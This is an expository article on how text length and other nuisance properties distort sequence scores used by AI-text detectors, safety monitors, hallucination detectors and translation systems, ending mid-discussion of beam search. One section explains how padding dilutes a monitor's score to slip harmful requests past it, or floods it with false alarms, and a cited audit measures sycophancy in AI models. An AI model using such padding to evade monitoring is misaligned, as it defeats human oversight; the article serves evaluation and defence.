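# Length and Other Nuisance Effects in Sequence Scores Used for Detection and Safety

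## How length enters a sequence score

A sequence score is a single number for a whole text or recording, which a program computes from scores of its parts. Detectors of AI-written text use such scores, as do speech systems that check who is talking and safety monitors that look for harmful requests to an AI system or harmful answers from it. The program compares the score with a cut-off, and somebody acts on the result, for instance by questioning a student about an essay or sending a conversation to a human reviewer. But the score also changes with properties it isn't meant to measure, most obviously length. Two harmless texts, one of ten words and one of ten pages, can fall on opposite sides of the same cut-off.

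Much of the effect of length on a sequence score can be worked out by arithmetic, without looking at data. It depends on the aggregation rule, which combines many small scores into one. A sum, a mean and a maximum each respond to length differently, and many other rules, such as an average of the highest few scores, fall somewhere between them.

### Tokens, scores and thresholds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example using a simple model of restaurant queries that predicts each word from only the word before it. For the sentence "I want English food", the model makes five predictions, four for the words and one for the end of the sentence, with probabilities of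 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68. Their product, about 0.000031, is the probability of the sentence. Such products soon become too small for a computer to handle, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In natural logarithms the five values are −1.39, −1.11, −6.81, −0.69 and −0.39, and their sum, −10.39, is the log-likelihood of the sentence. About two thirds of that total comes from the token "English" after "want".

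A token's surprisal is the negative of its log-probability, so less likely tokens have larger surprisal. A safety monitor may instead use a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores each token on, for example, how much it looks like part of a harmful request. Speech systems score frames, which are slices of sound a few hundredths of a second long. The arithmetic below applies to all of these scores.

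In the notation of *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026), a paper on detecting AI text in short passages, a detector declares a text x "machine" when its score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases, such as human-written or harmless texts, that the detector flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of positive cases that it flags. A detector that flags 50 of 1,000 human texts and 600 of 1,000 AI texts has a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 60%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Even a false-positive rate of 1% can create a lot of work, because a monitor that reads 100,000 harmless conversations would send 1,000 of them to reviewers.

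AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two AI texts score 3 and 5 and two human texts score 1 and 4, the AI text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

All three figures depend on the mix of texts in the test set. If half the texts are long and half are short, a false-positive rate of 5% could be an average of 1% on the long texts and 9% on the short ones.

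### Sums drift with length

A text's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can exceed 0, so adding a token can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. If the tokens average −0.5, the expected log-likelihood is −5 for a text of 10 tokens and −20 for a text of 40. In general, the expected sum of n token scores with mean μ is nμ. Suppose a detector flags every text with a log-likelihood above −10, on the theory that language models write predictable prose. At −0.5 per token, it flags a typical text only if the text has fewer than 20 tokens, whether a person or a model wrote it. Murray and Chiang (2018) explain in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* that the same sum is the standard score for ranking candidate translations, where it favours candidates that stop early.

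A footnote in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter helps explain why the drift is so large. Without an end-of-sentence marker, the probabilities of all sentences of any given length would add up to one. There are vastly more possible sentences of 40 tokens than of 10, so a typical 40-token sentence would have a far lower probability. A very low log-likelihood is therefore unremarkable in a long text.

In real prose, total surprisal grows almost linearly with length. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, added up the surprisals in each of 925 Reddit stories, roughly 100 to 2,500 tokens long, and fitted a line with a slope of 2.56 per token. Log-likelihood therefore falls by about 6,000 units from the shortest stories to the longest, and any difference between two writers has to be detected against that variation.

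For negative cases, the mean of the summed score stays the same as length increases only if the token scores average zero, and even then the spread grows. The sum of n independent token scores with standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ√n. If σ is 1, that is about 3 for 10 tokens and about 32 for 1,000. If the sums are normally distributed with mean zero, fewer than 0.1% of the 10-token texts exceed a threshold of 10, compared with about 38% of the 1,000-token texts.

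### Means hold still only under conditions

Dividing the sum by n is the simplest form of length normalization, which is any adjustment meant to make scores comparable across sequences of different lengths. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts a text, also divides by n, since it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The restaurant sentence has an average log-probability of −2.08 and a perplexity of about 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words at each step.

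The token count n depends on the model, because models split text into tokens differently. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. A per-token threshold is likewise specific to the model that produced the scores, so anyone who changes the model has to set the threshold again.

Even if the expected token score is the same at every length, the mean score varies less in longer texts. The standard deviation of a mean of n independent token scores is σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of tokens halves it. Suppose the token scores of negative texts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.2. At 25 tokens, the threshold is one standard deviation above the centre, and the false-positive rate is about 16%. At 100 tokens, it is two standard deviations above, and the rate falls to 2.3%. At 400 tokens, the rate is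 about 3 in 100,000.

With a fixed threshold, the effect of length on recall depends on the average token score of the positive cases. If that average is 0.3, above the threshold, recall rises from 69% at 25 tokens to 98% at 400. If it is 0.15, below the threshold, recall falls from 40% to 16% over the same range, because averaging over more tokens makes it less likely that chance high scores will lift a text above the threshold. The performance of real text detectors also changes with length when users keep one threshold for all lengths, though the direction varies by detector.

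These figures assume independent tokens, but tokens in real text are not independent, since a difficult sentence usually contains several difficult ones. Janga and Zhan account for this with an effective-sample-size ratio ρ, which changes the variance of the mean from σ²/n to σ²/(ρn). If neighbouring token scores have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.3 for each further token between them, ρ is about 0.54. A hundred tokens then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.14 instead of the 0.10 given by the simple formula. The standard deviation still falls in proportion to 1/√n.

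Correlations that span a whole document are a bigger problem, because they slow the rate at which the spread of a mean score falls with length. *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani, 2024) estimated the Hurst parameter H of token surprisals at about 0.70. H is 0.5 for independent steps and larger when dependence extends over long distances. The variance of a sum over n tokens grows as n to the power 2H, so the standard deviation of the mean falls as n to the power H − 1, here −0.3. Quadrupling the length therefore cuts the spread by about a third instead of a half. H also varies by type of text, from 0.50 for mathematics questions to 0.79 for GitHub code, so a correction that divides by the square root of n may suit one collection but badly understate the spread in another. The measurements used roughly the first 2,000 tokens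 of each document, so applying the exponent to much longer texts is a guess.

Some of the spread in mean log-probability remains however long the texts are, because documents differ from one another. A writer who likes rare words produces low log-probabilities throughout, so the mean of a long text settles at that writer's average rather than the population's. If the standard deviation is 0.2 between documents and 1 between independent tokens within a document, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.28 at 25 tokens and 0.20 at 2,500, and more text cannot reduce it below 0.2.

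### Why the token average moves

Log-probabilities often violate the condition that the token average stay the same at every length. The model has little or no preceding text from which to predict the first tokens, so it tends to give them lower log-probabilities. If the first ten tokens average −5 and all later ones −3, a text of n ≥ 10 tokens has an expected log-likelihood of −3n − 20 and an expected mean of −3 − 20/n. That mean rises from −5 at 10 tokens to −3.5 at 40 and −3.1 at 200, because the extra −20 from the opening is divided among more tokens.

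Studies agree that surprisal falls as context grows, but differ somewhat on where the effect fades out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that surprisal falls as a power law in a token's position within a window of 1,024 tokens. According to *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022), most of the benefit of context comes within the first 8 to 256 tokens, although proper nouns keep getting easier to predict for longer. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek found that surprisal was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context in general web text but seemed to level off in poetry.

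An average taken by position could mislead if the later parts of documents were easier to predict. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, avoided this by scoring the same 32 tokens repeatedly with more and more of the preceding text. In books and scientific papers, more context improved prediction at every length they tried. Their fitted exponents imply that each doubling of the context helps about four fifths as much as the doubling before it. Computer code and formal proofs followed a different curve, with no such steady decline at short range, so a position correction fitted on prose may not work for them.

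Short texts matter most when setting a threshold because the average changes fastest at short lengths. Lufkin and colleagues also found that differences between documents were many times larger than the effect of context on any one passage. The context effect still matters because missing context lowers the log-probabilities of short texts as a group, whereas differences between documents scatter scores in both directions. In a detector that flags predictable text, this shift moves short texts away from the threshold, while their wider spread carries more of them across it. Either effect can be larger. The shift and the wider spread do not occur together in every score. Janga and Zhan describe one score whose average on human text changes with length and another whose average stays flat.

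### Maxima collect false alarms

Some monitors flag a text as soon as any one token scores above the threshold, which amounts to using the maximum as the sequence score. Let p be the chance that a single harmless token exceeds the threshold by accident. If tokens are independent, the chance that none of n tokens does so is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 0.001, the false-positive rate is about 9.5% over 100 tokens and 63% over 1,000, so a threshold that is strict for one token is too loose for a long document. Keeping the rate at 1% over 1,000 tokens would require a p of about 0.00001, but the higher threshold would reduce recall on short texts, where a lower one would be enough.

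The maximum token score grows slowly with sequence length. If token scores are independent and standard normal, its expected value is about 1.5 over 10 tokens, 2.5 over 100 and 3.2 over 1,000. False alarms increase much faster because the threshold is far out in the tail, where a small shift in the maximum greatly changes how often it crosses the threshold.

Correlation between tokens lowers the false-positive rate here, though it doesn't help with the mean. When accidental high scores cluster together, they fall on fewer texts. If all the tokens in each block of ten had the same score, 1,000 tokens would give only 100 independent chances of a false positive, and the rate would be 9.5% again. The product np is an upper limit on the rate whatever the correlation, so it is a quick check when nobody has measured the dependence between tokens.

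The table compares the rules using a token average of −0.5 for the sum, a token standard deviation of 1 for the mean, and a per-token false-alarm chance of 0.001 for the maximum. The column for correlated tokens uses a spread of n to the power −0.3.

| Tokens | Centre of the sum | Spread of the mean, independent tokens | Spread of the mean, correlated tokens | False-alarm chance of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
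| 10 | −5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 40 | −20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.9% |
| 100 | −50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | −500 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 63% |

### Nuisance variables and confounders

A nuisance variable is a property that affects a score but that the score is not meant to measure. A confounder is a nuisance variable that is also correlated with the label, which is what the score should detect. Suppose a clinic weighs people in their coats to find out whether a diet works. The coats add a few kilograms, more for some people than for others. If dieters and non-dieters wear similar coats, the coats are a nuisance variable that adds noise to the comparison without favouring either group. They become a confounder if the clinic weighs the non-dieters in January, when coats are heavy, and the dieters in July, when coats are light. The diet will then seem to work even if it does nothing.

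Length can be a nuisance or a confounder. If the human and AI texts in a test set have the same range of lengths, length adds noise to the score and distributes errors unevenly between short and long texts. This lowers measured accuracy, which gives evaluators some warning. If the AI texts are 400 tokens long and the human texts are 100, a score that tracks length will separate them perfectly, even if it captures nothing about authorship. This confounding raises measured accuracy, so the failure appears only when someone submits a long human text.

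Other properties cause the same two kinds of trouble:

- Silence in a recording adds frames that contain no speech but still count in a sum or a mean.
- Genre changes how predictable the words are; poetry gets lower log-probabilities than encyclopedia articles.
- A writer's language background matters because a model predicts best the varieties of language that filled its training data. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "finna", a word in African American English that marks the immediate future and does not occur in other varieties.
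- Formatting, such as headings, lists and markup, brings in tokens with their own typical scores.
- Repetition makes text easy to predict, since a model that has the first copy of a passage in its context can largely foresee the second.

Several other nuisance effects correlate with length. A long recording can contain more silence, and a long document can contain more repeated phrases, so correcting for length alone may leave part of these effects in the score or remove something other than the effect of length.

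### Two errors an adversary can aim for

People who know that a detector will score their text can add padding, for example to avoid detection. Padding is material that changes the length of a sequence but not the content a detector should find. If 20 tokens of harmful content score 1 each and all other tokens score 0, the mean is 1 for the harmful content alone but 0.1 when it is part of a 200-token text. This weakening of a score as the relevant content becomes a smaller share of the sequence is called dilution. Padding can also bring a sum below its threshold if the added tokens have negative scores. It cannot lower a maximum if the original tokens keep their scores, but a language model scores each token in context, so padding placed before those tokens may change their scores.

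An attacker may instead aim to cause many false alarms. The maximum is the weaker rule here, because each additional harmless token is another chance to cross the threshold. Too many alarms can exhaust the reviewers, and if the operator raises the threshold to reduce them, recall falls for all texts. A test of a monitor therefore has to include both padded positive cases and long harmless ones, and report recall and the false-positive rate separately at each length.

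## Testing whether a score measures more than length

Arithmetic shows how length can move a score. To find out how much it does so in a particular detector, and how much of the detector's measured accuracy comes from it, an evaluator needs labelled cases. A table with the score, length and label of each case is enough for most checks, though it helps to record the source of each case as well, such as its topic or the model that wrote it. The checks are:

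1. Plot the score against length and compute their rank correlation, separately for positive and negative cases.
2. Use length alone as a detector and compute its AUROC.
3. Recompute the AUROC of the real score among cases of similar length.
4. Find out whether the labels themselves depend on length.

Much of the published evidence comes from hallucination detection, the task of flagging language model answers that contain false statements. Many detectors compute an uncertainty score, on the theory that a model's probabilities are more spread out when it makes something up.

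### Plots and rank correlations

Spearman's rank correlation ranks the texts by length and by score and measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. It doesn't require a linear relation. The evaluator should compute it within each class because a pooled correlation can arise even when length has no effect on the score. If the AI texts in a test set are longer than the human ones, any good detector of AI text will give longer texts higher scores on average. This difference between classes can't explain a correlation found among the human texts alone.

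A score can depend on length even when its correlation with length is near zero. For example, the mean of independent token scores can have a rank correlation with length of about zero, but its spread shrinks as length increases, so its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold changes several-fold. Plotting the score's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at each length makes the shrinking spread easy to see.

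In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the scores of several hallucination detectors correlate with answer length. Eigenscore, which is computed from a model's internal activations for several answers to the same question, had a Pearson correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral 7B. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral. The same score can therefore rise with length for one model and fall for another, so an evaluator who changes the model has to repeat the check. These correlations combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how much of the association would remain among right answers alone or wrong answers alone.

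Pooling over topics can also hide a correlation. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. A language model judge scored each response from 1 to 5. In a sample of 1,200 responses, the rank correlation between length and sycophancy was only 0.18. Within individual prompt categories, it reached 0.55 where the user claimed authority and 0.51 where the user proposed something unethical. It was −0.16 where the user demanded praise, because the most sycophantic replies there were short and effusive.

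Keough leaves two explanations open. The judge may give higher scores to longer replies, or longer replies may contain more flattery. The negative correlation for praise is evidence against a uniform bias toward longer replies, but the bias could still vary by category.

The audit also shows that significance tests can easily overstate such results. All 8,830 responses in the full data came from the same 350 prompts, and responses to one prompt resemble each other. Keough estimates that they carry as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide as they would be if all the responses were independent. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses.

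### Length as a rival detector

A length-only baseline uses the number of tokens or characters as its score. If negative cases tend to be longer than positive ones, its AUROC falls below 0.5. The evaluator should then reverse the score's sign, preferably using separate data to choose the direction.

Length alone can give a score an AUROC well above chance, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 of 100 AI texts and 20 of 100 human texts are long, and the rest are short. A score gives every long text a higher value than every short text and is otherwise random. In 64% of the pairs of one AI text and one human text, the AI text is long and the human text is short, so the AI text scores higher. In 4% the reverse is true. In the remaining 32%, both texts are in the same length group, and the AI text scores higher half the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80, even though the score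 measures only length.

Janiak and colleagues ran such baselines on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, which come from Google searches, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They compared known detectors with the length of a single answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. When the prompt contained five example answers and a language model graded the results, mean length had an average AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. For Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths reached 0.751, slightly above Eigenscore at 0.747 but below perplexity at 0.784. Without examples in the prompt, semantic entropy led mean length by more, with 0.712 against 0.645 for Mistral and 0.760 against 0.680 for Llama. Some detectors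 do add something to length, but readers can't tell whether a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 is one of them unless the paper also reports a length baseline.

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) found an even smaller gap in medical imaging. The study asked six models that process images and text three types of question about each of 856 chest X-rays, producing 15,408 outputs. A logistic regression on response length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the question type and the X-ray's complexity raised the AUROC only to 0.858.

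Much of length's success at detecting hallucinations comes from differences between types of question. Requests for a diagnosis produced responses averaging 1,876 characters, and at least 96% of these contained a hallucination in the five models that generate free text. Yes-or-no questions about a single finding produced responses averaging 299 characters, with far fewer hallucinations. The AUROC of length was 0.789 within diagnosis requests, 0.645 within open descriptions, and 0.449, slightly worse than guessing, within yes-or-no questions. Wang and Li propose sending outputs longer than 745 characters to human review. This catches 68.7% of hallucinated outputs and passes 89.3% of clean ones, but it would not help a clinic that asked only yes-or-no questions.

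A single summary number can be misleading for their data. Hallucination rates for the five length groups, from shortest to longest, were 59%, 35%, 75%, 93% and 97%. The shortest group breaks the trend because one model, which picks findings from a fixed list instead of writing prose, contributed many short and wrong outputs. Raw length over all outputs had an AUROC of 0.782. A logistic regression with a single input either preserves or reverses the order of the cases, so the figure of 0.843 probably comes from a different set of outputs, perhaps those with a readable confidence value.

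### Baselines that never query the model

The same approach works for nuisances other than length. An evaluator picks a property that should be irrelevant, builds the simplest detector that uses only that property, and compares it with the score being tested. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) did this for 22 hallucination detectors on six test sets. Four of the sets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. A baseline that only compares the words of the two answers, with no access to a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these sets, HaluEval, and 0.89 on a set of legal questions.

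DRIFT, the paper's own probe, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, but the baseline reached 0.98. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62. This drop is a stronger reason to doubt the 0.96 than the baseline's similar score is, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and still rank the cases quite differently. Most of the other detectors were near chance on most sets, with or without answers in the prompt.

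Some skill remained on HaluBench, where the prompt contains no answers. DRIFT and an older supervised probe averaged 0.88 over twelve models, although the word-comparison baseline scored 0.77 in the main results table. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method. Their main table contradicts this, with one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39, so the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is less well supported than the result on HaluEval.

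Membership tests, which are meant to establish whether a text was in a model's training data, need the same kind of control. They usually rely on the assumption that a model predicts its training data unusually well, so low surprisal counts as a sign of membership. But length and repetition also affect surprisal. One adjustment divides the total surprisal by the size of the text after compression with a general-purpose program such as zlib. Compressed size grows with length and shrinks with repetition, so the division cancels part of both effects. It works less well for short texts, in which the program finds few earlier phrases to reuse and the fixed overhead of the compressed file matters more. It also can't correct for a phrase that is common elsewhere but occurs only once in the text.

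No such division can correct for other differences between the members and non-members in a test set. Suppose a researcher takes articles from before the model's training cut-off as members and later articles as non-members. A classifier that reads only the articles can separate them by dates and by the names of people who became prominent recently. It never queries the model, so it learns nothing about what the model memorized. A membership test's AUROC is evidence of memorization only if it exceeds that classifier's. A better design draws members and non-members at random from the same collection, which requires knowing which part of the collection went into training.

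### Comparing cases of similar length

When a length baseline matches the detector, the detector may be measuring only length. Comparing cases of similar length tests this. The evaluator sorts cases into length bins and computes the AUROC within each bin, so that positive cases are compared only with negative cases of similar length. In the invented example above, the AUROC drops from 0.80 for the pooled cases to 0.5, or chance, in both bins. Pooling can also hide real skill that is visible within bins, as when positive cases tend to be short and the score rises with length.

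Narrower bins remove more of the length effect but contain fewer cases. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.05, so the estimate from a single bin could be 0.65 or 0.85. Averaging the AUROCs across bins, weighted by the number of positive-negative pairs in each, gives a more stable estimate. The evaluator can instead match each positive case with a negative one whose length is within, say, 10%. Matching discards cases without a partner, and the evaluator should report how many, since the result holds only for lengths at which both classes occur. If there are too few cases for either method, the evaluator can use regression on length.

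Cases of equal length may still differ in topic or difficulty. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, acknowledges this limit of its own length-matched evaluation, which is observational. It therefore also reports an experiment that lengthened a model's reasoning without adding information. Two uncertainty scores moved in opposite directions because they combined token scores by different rules.

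### When the labels depend on length

All these checks assume the labels are correct. In hallucination research the labels often come from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Its precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the answer, and its recall is that number divided by the length of the reference. The usual version, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, and researchers commonly label answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations.

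Janiak and colleagues give the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. A model answered with a correct twelve-word sentence that ended in the year. Its precision is 1/12 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15, and the rule marks it as a hallucination. When the reference is one word, a correct answer of n words scores at most 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 for answers of six or more words. In their data, every answer of more than 100 tokens fell below the threshold, whether it was right or wrong.

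The effect is large for a model that tends to answer in full sentences. On NQ-Open without example answers, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to a judge model, GPT-4o mini. The table shows how the AUROC of five detectors changed when Janiak and colleagues replaced the ROUGE labels with the judge's.

| Detector (Mistral, NQ-Open, no examples) | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
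|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (spread of internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, length was the best of the nine scores tested. Perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is the difference divided by the lower value. The drop is 31% of the original value, though it is perhaps most useful to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Semantic entropy went from last place in the table to first. But perplexity hardly changed for Llama on the same questions (0.709 to 0.700), and it improved on TriviaQA.

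To justify trusting the judge, three people independently rated 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge agreed with them far better than ROUGE did, with an F1 of 0.83 compared with 0.57. The answers were chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed on them, so these figures don't estimate either method's accuracy on ordinary answers. The results also give both methods a recall of 0.957, but if the two had disagreed on every answer, their recalls would add up to 1. Either they agreed on some of the 200 answers, or one of the figures is wrong.

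Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when wrong labels matter. Let A be the AUROC of a score with perfect labels. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the score among answers with the same true label, their formula simplifies to

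measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1).

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better detector still scores higher, and it will whenever a + b exceeds 1 and the sample is large enough.

The ranking of detectors becomes unreliable when labelling errors are related to the score, and a shared dependence on length is enough to cause this. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, half short and half long, and half of each group is correct. A labeller judges every short answer correctly but marks every long answer wrong. Length is unrelated to whether an answer is actually correct, so its true AUROC as a detector of wrong answers is 0.5, but its measured AUROC is 0.83. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. A benchmark with these labels would therefore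 rank length above the better detector, and collecting more data of the same kind would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

Santilli and colleagues then tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four sets of questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Length baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or similarity between text embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from judge models. Four people also rated each of 450 answers, and the judge models agreed with them best. ROUGE-L recall came next when an answer had to contain every word of the reference to count as correct. This measure doesn't penalize long answers, but a model could exploit it by listing several guesses.

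These results support judge models for short factual questions, the only kind either team tested. Length may still affect judges elsewhere, and the correlations in the sycophancy audit are a reason for caution with longer replies. Santilli and colleagues also warn that a judge may share errors with a detector built on the same model. A direct check is to have people relabel perhaps 50 cases from each length bin and compare the automatic labels' error rates across bins. If correct long answers are labeled "wrong" more often than correct short ones, the labels are unfit for testing any score that varies with length.

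Even perfectly accurate labels can depend on length because of how they are defined. In *HalluCXR*, an output counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one error. If each statement had an independent 5% chance of being false, 23% of outputs with five statements and 79% of those with thirty would count as hallucinated. The same formula gives the false-alarm rate of a maximum. Whether this is a defect depends on the use. A radiologist who must check every report has reason to care about any error, while someone comparing the reliability of two models should count errors per statement.

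### When length carries information

Length sometimes predicts the label for reasons other than faulty grading or an unbalanced test set. The best evidence concerns reasoning traces, the text that some language models write while working towards an answer. *U-Space* reports that traces leading to wrong answers were longer on all four of its benchmarks, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those of traces leading to correct answers, although the two distributions overlapped substantially.

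Hard questions could explain such a gap, since they cause both long traces and wrong answers. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing right and wrong responses to the same problem. Two small reasoning models answered 150 mathematics problems ten times each, and only problems with both right and wrong answers were kept. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for one model and 5,910 for the other. Length is therefore related to something about the individual attempt, not only to the problem.

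Grading is a less likely explanation in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which tested eight models on five benchmarks. The grader compared only the final number or option letter, so the length of the preceding text could not affect the comparison. Output length still reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. Any such study should also check whether truncation links length to errors, since a trace that hits the generation limit, here 32,768 tokens, may stop before the final answer and count as wrong for that reason alone.

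Studies disagree on how far the length signal generalizes. Althoubi cites earlier work by Devic and colleagues, who found that trace length had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models but only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi compared models with reasoning mode on and off and found no such difference in open-ended mathematics. The strongest length signal in Althoubi's study came from a model without reasoning training, and answer format explained the pattern better than reasoning training did. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), longer traces went with slightly better results for most models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the accuracy measure rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of traces to 0.58 in the longest. All correlations were below 0.2, and they were statistically significant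 for only two models.

Anyone using trace length as a signal therefore has to establish its direction and strength on the model and task at hand. The same is true of other confidence signals. In one model tested by Althoubi, a high log-probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was switched off but an error when it was switched on. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Using such signals to weight votes among several answers did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

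### Deciding which case applies

Whether to remove length from a score depends on why length and label are related. The evaluator should first make sure that the labels don't depend on length, then compute the length-only baseline within groups that share a source, such as the same question, type of prompt or model. If the baseline stays clearly above 0.5 within these groups, length should be kept only if the relation also holds where the detector will be used. No calculation on the test set can settle whether it does.

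| Result of the checks | Role of length | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The score changes with length among negative cases, but length alone doesn't predict the label | Nuisance | Correct the score or set thresholds by length |
| Length predicts the label, but only because of the grading or the way someone assembled the data | Confounder | Repair the labels or match the lengths, and disregard the pooled AUROC |
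| Length predicts sound labels within the same source, and should do so in use | Signal | Enter length as a separate input and report what the score adds to it |

Entering length as a separate predictor keeps its contribution visible, so the operator can drop it if the relation between length and the label changes. This option in the table rarely applies to misuse detectors, because the people whose texts they score can choose how much to write. When an adversary controls length, it is a nuisance in use, even if it predicts the label well in the test set.

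## Choosing a length correction in machine translation

Translation engineers of the 2010s had to correct their scores for length because their systems otherwise produced outputs that were too short. They proposed several formulas and measured how each one changed translation quality. Those systems have mostly been replaced. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that has almost completely moved to large language models. But the measurements still show what a correction can and can't achieve, and length also affects the automatic metrics that now help to train translation models and select their outputs.

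### Why short outputs scored best

A neural translation system of that period scored each candidate, including its end-of-sentence token, by its log-likelihood given the source sentence. There are too many possible outputs to score them all, so the system used beam search. At each step, it extended its partial translations by one token and kept only the k with the highest scores, where k is the beam size.

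Every token lowers the score, so the model can avoid short outputs only by giving the end token a low enough probability early. Murray and Chiang give the example of a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in pairs rowing. The empty translation, which is just the end token, has a log-likelihood of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by its third token. A narrow search still returns a full sentence because the end token ranks 622nd among the possible first tokens, so a beam of 10 drops it immediately.

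Murray and Chiang attribute the problem to label bias, which affects models that generate a sentence one token at a time. Suppose a toy model translates the French "un hélicoptère". It first gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", three nouns are possible and "helicopter" has a probability of 0.6, so "a helicopter" scores 0.36. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", so "an autogyro" scores higher, at 0.4. The model has overestimated "an" but can't correct this later, because the probabilities of the continuations must add up to one. The end token is the extreme case because nothing follows it, so no later token can lower the score of a translation that stops too early.

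Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model could give its best score to a bad output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad outputs. Each bad output then has a probability of about 10^−13, while each good abstract has about 10^−30. The most probable output would therefore be bad, even though a random draw from the model almost never would be. This account is compatible with label bias, and it helps explain why the problem is worst for long sentences, which have more valid translations, each with a smaller share of the probability. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation also fell as source sentences got longer, but not fast enough to offset this.

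### Why wider search made translations worse

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that quality peaked at beam sizes between 4 and about 30, depending on the language pair, and then declined, even though a wider beam examines more candidates and should find better ones. The usual measure of quality was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system scored 24.9 BLEU with a beam of 10 but only 3.7 with a beam of 1,000. With the larger beam, its outputs totaled 31% of the correct length, and 37.3% of them were empty.

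Missing words account for this entire drop. BLEU multiplies the score of a short output by exp(1 − 1/ratio), where the ratio is output length divided by reference length. That factor is about 0.89 for the narrow beam and 0.11 for the wide one. Without it, the scores would be about 28 and 34, so the words the wide beam produced matched the references at least as well as those from the narrow beam.

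Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, explain the decline in two steps. A wider beam reaches the end token sooner because it follows more partial translations, and the shortest finished candidates then tend to score highest.

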